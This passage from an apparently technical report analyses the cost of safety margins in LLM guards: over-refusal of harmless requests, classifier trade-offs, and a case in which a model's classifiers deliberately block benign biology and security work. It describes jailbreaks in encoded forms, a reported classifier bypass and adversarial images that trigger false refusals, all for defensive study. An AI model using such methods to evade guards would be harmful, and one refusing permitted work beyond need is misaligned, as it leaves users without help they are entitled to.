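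TRACE avoids fading memory by rereading the conversation at every turn, which probably explains some of its lead. It still let through 14.5% of the attacks on average. A guard that reads the history better still needs a margin for the cases it misreads. But a margin doesn't make up for missing memory. The CUSUM monitor in *Breaking the Assumptions* already flagged clean conversations more often than jailbreaks, so a lower alarm limit would mostly have added false alarms.

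## What safety margins cost

A margin makes a guard act on text that hasn't reached the boundary, and most of that text is harmless. A steering guard changes its wording, a blocking guard leaves the user without an answer, and a guard that passes the request to a weaker model gives a worse answer. Checking the text also takes computing power and can delay the response.

Most of the experiments described so far don't isolate these losses. The CBF-LLM and BarrierSteer experiments varied settings other than the margin, and Singh and colleagues measured control effort in a simulation that didn't involve language. Hu and colleagues did vary the margin, and even a tiny one lowered exam accuracy a lot. Separate calculations for distortion and refusals help explain why the losses can be large in one case and close to zero in another.

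### What a margin does to the wording

At each step, the filtered distribution diverges from the model's own by −ln S, where S is the total probability of the tokens the filter keeps. In the four-token example, the divergence without a margin is 0.69 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural). A margin of 0.1 also removes the barely admissible token B, which reduces S to 0.2 and raises the divergence to 1.61 nats.

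| Margin m | Tokens left | Probability left | Divergence (nats) | Average score of the next text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | B, C, D | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.162 |
| 0.1 | C, D | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.375 |
| 0.4 | D | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.600 |

How much a margin changes the model's output distribution depends on how much probability the removed tokens held, and only indirectly on the size of the margin. In the example, any margin above 0.02 and up to 0.3 produces the same change of 1.61 nats, because no token scores in between. On a harmless prompt, the tokens near the boundary might hold only 0.1% of the probability, and removing them changes the distribution by 0.001 nats. The change is large when the prompt has made borderline tokens likely, which happens with attacks and also with legitimate prompts such as a pharmacist's question about overdoses.

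Divergence from the unfiltered model adds up over an answer. If a margin removes 1% of the probability at each of 500 tokens, the total is about 5 nats, and the unfiltered model would write a text that passes every check only 0.7% of the time. A single step that leaves 0.7% of the probability produces the same divergence. Divergence measures how unusual the text is for the model rather than how much worse it is for the reader, who might not notice the scattered small changes but would probably notice the abrupt one.

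### How often a filter disturbs a safe answer

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, May 2026) introduces a filter with a limit on needless interference. The filter scores a partial answer by the probability p that the finished answer would be harmful if the model continued unfiltered. It permits a token only if p stays at or below a threshold τ, so h = τ − p. A margin of m lowers the threshold to τ − m. The filter keeps the model's relative probabilities among the permitted tokens, as CBF-LLM does.

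An intervention is unnecessary if the unfiltered answer would have been safe. Let p₀ be the probability that the model's unfiltered answer to a prompt is harmful. Einbinder and colleagues prove that the share of safe answers that the filter would disturb is at most

(1 − τ)/τ × the average of p₀/(1 − p₀)

with the average taken over the prompts behind those safe answers.

The proof tracks the odds of harm, p/(1 − p), as the answer grows. Among answers that end safely, the average odds stay at their starting value, p₀/(1 − p₀). The filter acts only when the odds exceed τ/(1 − τ). For example, if the average is 0.05, the odds can be 1 or higher at any given point in at most 5% of these answers, because odds are never negative. Ville's inequality extends this limit from a single point to the whole answer, so the bound doesn't grow with length.

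Starting from a limit of 0.5, a margin raises the bound as follows:

| Margin m | Highest harm probability allowed | Safe answers disturbed at most, if p₀ = 5% | Safe answers disturbed at most, if p₀ = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 5.3% | 25% |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 12% | 58% |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 21% | 100% |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 47% | no limit |

The bound reaches 100% when the limit equals p₀. A wide margin can therefore have only a modest downside for a model that is rarely harmful on its own, but it has a much larger one for a less safe model, which needs the margin more.

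The bound assumes that the filter uses the exact value of p. In practice a small network estimates p from the model's hidden states, so Einbinder and colleagues adjust the limit until the filter disturbs no more than a chosen share of a separate collection of safe answers. The measured rates were close to the chosen ones. This guarantee covers prompts like those in the collection, but not harmless text that someone has altered to trigger the guard.

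A comparison with an older steering method shows roughly how much disturbance to safe answers accompanies a gain in safety. The table lists the share of answers that a language model judged harmless and the share of safe answers that the filter was allowed to disturb at the chosen setting.

| Dataset | Harmless, no filter | Harmless, with filter | Safe answers the filter may disturb |
|---|---|---|---|
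| HH-RLHF | 84% | 93.5% | 45% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 93.5% | 85% |
| BeaverTails | 86% | 92.5% | 65% |

These are high rates of interference for gains of 6.5 to 17.5 points. Einbinder and colleagues chose the settings to match the rival method, not as recommendations, and a single changed token counts as a disturbance. Across their tests, the filter's answers stayed closer to the unfiltered model's than the answers from three rival methods did, and were about as helpful as those answers or more helpful. The model that judged the answers had also labelled the training data for the filter's score, which may have raised the results for every method that used that score. None of the prompts came from an attack built to defeat the filter.

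Moving the limit also changes which score errors matter, since an error affects the filter's decision only when the token's score is near the limit. In the four-token example, an error of 0.05 could wrongly exclude token B when the limit is zero, shifting 60% of the probability to other tokens. With a margin of 0.1, no token scores within 0.05 of the limit, so the same error changes nothing. That benefit is accidental, and a margin that moves the limit to where many tokens score makes the filter less stable.

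A margin also increases the number of tokens the filter tries. The filter draws a token from the model, checks it and draws again if it fails, which takes 1/S draws on average. In the example, that is two draws without a margin and five with a margin of 0.1. Einbinder and colleagues limit the number of draws and take the best candidate if all of them fail. With a limit of ten, all the draws would fail at 0.1% of steps without the margin and at about 11% with it. At those steps the filter would output a token that violates the margin, and this would happen most often on the prompts where the margin matters most.

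### What a margin costs in refusals

Suppose a guard blocks every request that scores below its limit. Harmless requests score 0.6 on average and harmful ones −0.4, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2. With the limit at zero, a harmful request passes only if it scores at least two standard deviations above the harmful average, which 2.3% do. The guard blocks a harmless request only if it scores more than three standard deviations below the harmless average, which 0.13% do.

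Now suppose an attacker rewrites harmful requests in a way that raises each score by 0.4. The average score of these requests moves to zero, and half of them pass. Raising the limit by a margin of 0.4 brings their pass rate back to 2.3%. But the limit is then only one standard deviation below the average harmless score, so the guard refuses 15.9% of harmless requests.

For a service that receives a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful, the numbers are:

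| | No attack, m = 0 | Attack, m = 0 | Attack, m = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 23 | 500 | 23 |
| Harmless requests refused | 1,350 | 1,350 | 158,500 |

The margin makes the guard refuse about 330 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one it stops. If only 100 in a million requests are harmful, the ratio rises to 3,300. The ratio is also higher when nobody attacks, because the guard still refuses the extra harmless requests but the margin has only 23 harmful ones left to stop. The 2.3% chance of getting through applies to a single attempt, so an attacker with 30 independent attempts would still have an even chance of succeeding at least once.

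The guard blocks far fewer harmless requests if it separates them better from attacked ones. In the next table, only the standard deviation of the scores changes, and the margin is set so that 2.3% of attacked requests pass.

| Standard deviation | Margin needed | Refusals per million harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 345,000 |
| 0.20 | 0.4 | 159,000 |
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 23,000 |
| 0.10 | 0.2 | 32 |

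Making the score harder to manipulate also reduces refusals of harmless requests. If the attacker could raise scores by only 0.2, a margin of 0.2 would be enough at the original standard deviation, and the guard would refuse 23,000 harmless requests per million instead of 159,000.

The exact figures depend on the assumption that scores follow a bell curve, especially the 32 in the last row, which comes from the far end of the tail. Real scores can cluster differently, as the exam questions did in a narrow band just above zero in Hu and colleagues' test. Whatever the shape of the distribution, moving the limit reduces one type of error and increases the other, and only a better scoring method reduces both.

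### Moving a threshold along the trade-off curve

*Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) measured this trade-off on five guards that screen requests before a model answers. The attacks presented harmful requests in eleven encoded forms, some as text and some as images. An attack counted as successful if any form worked, which made the success rate about four times the average for a single form.

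They also built a preprocessor that transcribes images and restates encoded requests in plain language so that the guard can read them. In a further step, the guard screens the transcribed text both before and after it is restated. To measure over-refusal, they used OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful. Without any guard, the attacks on the one target model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, succeeded on 89% of harmful requests, and the model refused 25.8% of the harmless ones.

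| Guard | Attack success, guard alone | Attack success, all steps | Over-refusal, guard alone | Over-refusal, all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 77 | 43 | 48.2 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | 75 | 50 | 49.3 | 83.2 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 84 | 63 | 65.2 | 84.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66 | 49 | 29.0 | 35.5 |
| ThinkGuard | 79 | 58 | 44.3 | 61.8 |

Zhang and colleagues measured 30 combinations across two target models, and none brought attack success down to 40% while refusing fewer than 70% of the harmless prompts. To check whether badly chosen thresholds were to blame, they moved each guard's threshold through its full range, but each guard only moved along the trade-off curve. A margin on this kind of guard only shifts the threshold, so a margin alone would not have improved the trade-off either.

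Giving a guard new information sometimes worked much better than making it stricter. When text-only guards received a transcript of each image, Llama Guard 3 blocked 70 percentage points more of the image attacks and only 9 points more of the harmless images. WildGuard blocked 84 points more of the attacks but also 69 points more of the harmless images, about eight times the increase for Llama Guard 3. Zhang and colleagues call the result of one change to the wording of the preprocessor's instruction "a stricter classifier, not a better one". That change blocked 13 points more attacks and 23 points more harmless requests.

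The over-refusal figures are far higher than any public service would accept, partly because every prompt in the benchmark was hard. The curve also covers only guards that read the request and not the response. A decoding-time guard reads both, and may separate harmless from harmful text better. Zhang and colleagues' full system called the target model 2.2 times as often as a guard alone and took 1.9 times as long.

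### What deployed classifiers cost

Refusal rates are much lower on ordinary traffic. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested the first version of Anthropic's classifiers on 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed by 23.7%. The increase in refusals amounts to only 19 conversations, and Anthropic noted that it wasn't statistically significant.

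For the 2026 successor, which guards against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Cunningham and colleagues report refusals of 0.05% over a month of traffic. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes this as an 87% drop and puts the added computing cost at about 1%. The drop looks smaller in Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison, because the older design refused only 0.073% of production traffic there:

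| System | Computing cost, older design = 100 | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads prompt and response together | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe of hidden states, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

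On these figures, refusals fell by about a third from the older design to the final one, and compute use fell by more than 96%. The final system refuses slightly more than the two intermediate ones. The vulnerability rates are less certain than the refusal and compute figures because they come from only 13, 2, 5 and 1 discoveries, and differences that small could be due to chance.

A rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals per million requests, and some of the refused requests may have been harmful. The rate is low partly because these classifiers cover a narrow subject that doesn't come up in most conversations. It is therefore weak evidence of how many harmless requests a margin would block on one that many people ask about.

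### Claude Fable 5 and the users who pay

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a much larger safety margin than any earlier release, because it judged the model's abilities in cybersecurity and biology to be unusually dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses "safety margin" in almost the same sense as this report. The company deliberately set the classifiers to trigger on requests that it knew were probably benign.

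When the classifiers flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model's abilities, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead, so the conversation can continue. Anthropic reported at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure is not directly comparable with the 0.05% above, because a session can contain many requests and the classifiers cover more subjects.

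The effect on some users was far greater than 5%. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Fable 5 refused nearly all the biology and cybersecurity questions in tests by the evaluation company Vals AI. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the model scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Across all of Vals AI's tests, counting refusals as failures lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. An average over all users can therefore barely change even if biologists lose most of the service.

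On GPQA, falling back to Opus 4.8 recovered nearly 38 points that outright refusals would have lost. The fallback may recover less on harder work. In Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed by itself, compared with a 17.6% pass rate on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over. The two groups contained different tasks, so the gap isn't a clean measure of lost capability.

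Researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities that its classifiers should have blocked, and the US government then imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model for more than two weeks. Anthropic's tests found that weaker, widely available models could identify the same vulnerabilities. According to the company, the bypass had entered only the safety margin and hadn't reached the dangerous abilities behind it. If that is right, the margin worked as intended, because the bypass did no serious harm. This is Anthropic's own interpretation, however, and nobody has published a comparison with a narrower margin.

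Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

Anthropic at first didn't tell users when a separate set of safeguards, for requests about developing advanced language models, took effect. The company explained that "visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust", while hidden ones can be narrower and cause fewer false alarms (quoted in Willison, 2026). Attackers who can't tell which of their attempts the guard caught learn less from each one about where the boundary is, so the guard needs less room for error. But users also can't tell when they are getting a worse answer. After protests, Anthropic made the safeguards visible and apologised, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers.

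### False refusals as an attack

A margin brings harmless requests closer to the limit, and an attacker can exploit this by pushing them across it so that the guard refuses them. In the refusal model, if an attacker lowers the scores of harmless requests by 0.3, the guard refuses 6.7% of them without a margin and 69% with a margin of 0.4.

In the same model, an attacker who wants half of the harmful requests accepted has to raise the requests' scores by 0.4 without a margin and by 0.8 with one. Getting half of the harmless requests refused means lowering their scores by 0.6 without a margin but by only 0.2 with one. The two distances add up to 1 in both cases, which is the gap between the average scores, so a margin can increase one distance only by reducing the other.

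In August 2026, Shi and colleagues tested altered images that could bring such an attack to ordinary users. An attacker would post the images online, and people unaware of the alteration would use them in legitimate requests. The images caused false alarms in 78 to 84% of cases, even though the attacker doesn't know what those people will write. The attacker could also choose the type of violation that the guard reported, such as violence, which could get an innocent user into more trouble than a plain refusal would.

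Shi and colleagues show that harmless inputs can be moved a long way, but they didn't vary the guards' thresholds, so their results don't measure how much a wider margin would help the attacker. For a decoding-time guard, the nearest equivalent of these inputs would be a document or web page that a user asks the model to summarise.

Shi and colleagues also warn that frustrated users may switch the guard off, which would leave the service less protected than a narrower margin would have. An operator can respond to sudden refusals by narrowing the margin, but an attacker might cause them in order to get the margin narrowed.

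### A second check instead of a refusal

The guard doesn't have to refuse everything inside the margin. It can send that text to a stronger classifier and refuse only if the second check agrees. In the refusal model, suppose that the second classifier's scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 and that it uses a limit of 0.2. If its errors are independent of the first guard's, the results are:

| Design | Harmless requests refused, per million | Attacked harmful requests that pass | Harmless requests the stronger classifier checks |
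|---|---|---|---|
| First guard alone, m = 0.4 | 159,000 | 2.3% | none |
| Stronger classifier alone, m = 0.2 | 32 | 2.3% | all |
| First guard, then stronger classifier | 5 | 4.5% | 15.9% |

The two-stage design almost eliminates refusals and runs the compute-heavy classifier on about a sixth of harmless requests. But it lets through twice as many harmful requests, because a request can pass either by scoring above the first limit, skipping the second check, or by failing the first check and passing the second. The operator could compensate by widening the first margin, which would require more computing power rather than more refusals.

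Cunningham and colleagues' final system works roughly this way. Its probe sends 5.5% of traffic to a second stage. If the probe refused that traffic instead, refusals would be about 110 times as common.

The probe also means the first check needs almost no extra compute. In an earlier two-stage version, a small language model screened all traffic and sent about 10% to a larger one, and the screening used about 77% of the system's compute. A probe instead reuses hidden states the model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that probing every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter model. Nearly all the remaining compute goes to the second stage, so a first-stage margin that sends three times as much text there would roughly triple the total.

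The benefit depends on the two checks making different mistakes. If the second classifier repeated all the first guard's errors, it would refuse the same harmless requests and miss the same attacks. On jailbreak attempts collected from human testers, two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other more than the probe's scores agreed with those of a separate classifier. Combining the probe with that classifier gave the lowest attack success rate.

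A second check takes time, so the guard must either pause a streaming answer while the check runs or let the text continue unchecked. TrajGuard pauses the answer, and its language-model judge prevents some false alarms, which suggests that the delay can be worthwhile.

### Different margins for different harms

A single margin treats a rude joke and a nerve agent alike. Suppose that answering a harmful request does damage H and refusing a harmless one costs R. An operator who wants to keep the expected loss low should refuse when p·H is greater than (1 − p)·R, which means when p exceeds

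R/(R + H)

The limit on p is 10% if the damage is 9 times the harm from a refusal (R), and 0.1% if it is 999 times R. The fallback to a weaker model lowers R because the user still gets an answer, which justifies a wider margin.

Using the wide margin only for dangerous subjects avoids most of the refusals. If 1% of harmless requests concern such a subject and only those get the margin of 0.4, the refusal model gives about 2,900 refusals per million harmless requests instead of 159,000. More than half of those 2,900 refusals are of requests about the dangerous subject. The guard also needs a classifier to recognise the subject, and an attacker can try to fool that classifier too.

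Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers for Fable 5 use a safety margin. Anthropic sorts requests into four categories and aims to block the two most dangerous, which include writing malware and developing exploits. It expects to allow many requests in a third, low-risk category, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, but still blocks "a large fraction" of them as a margin. It doesn't intend to block ordinary defensive work, such as debugging and reading logs, but the margin sometimes blocks it. Professional security testing falls into a blocked category because the classifier can't verify who is authorised to do it. Anthropic plans to give some vetted users access with fewer safeguards, in effect a smaller margin for people less likely to cause harm.

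### Better scores

Of these remedies, only improving the score lets an operator narrow the margin without giving up protection. If a guard averaged two scores with independent errors, the standard deviation in the refusal model would fall from 0.2 to about 0.14. The margin could then shrink from 0.4 to 0.28, and refusals would fall from 159,000 to about 12,500 per million. In practice the gain would be smaller, because two classifiers trained on similar examples share some of their errors and an attack may mislead both.

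The clearest public example is in biology, where Anthropic released Fable 5 with almost all requests blocked. The company then spent several weeks rewriting the rules that define harmful content, with advice from outside experts, and retraining the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the new classifier reduced biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. Questions about symptoms and lab results benefited most, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model.

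The company says it confirmed that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but it published no attack success rates for the old and new versions. Part of the 85% may therefore come from a narrower safety margin rather than a better score. Separating the two effects would require comparing the versions at equal attack success rates.
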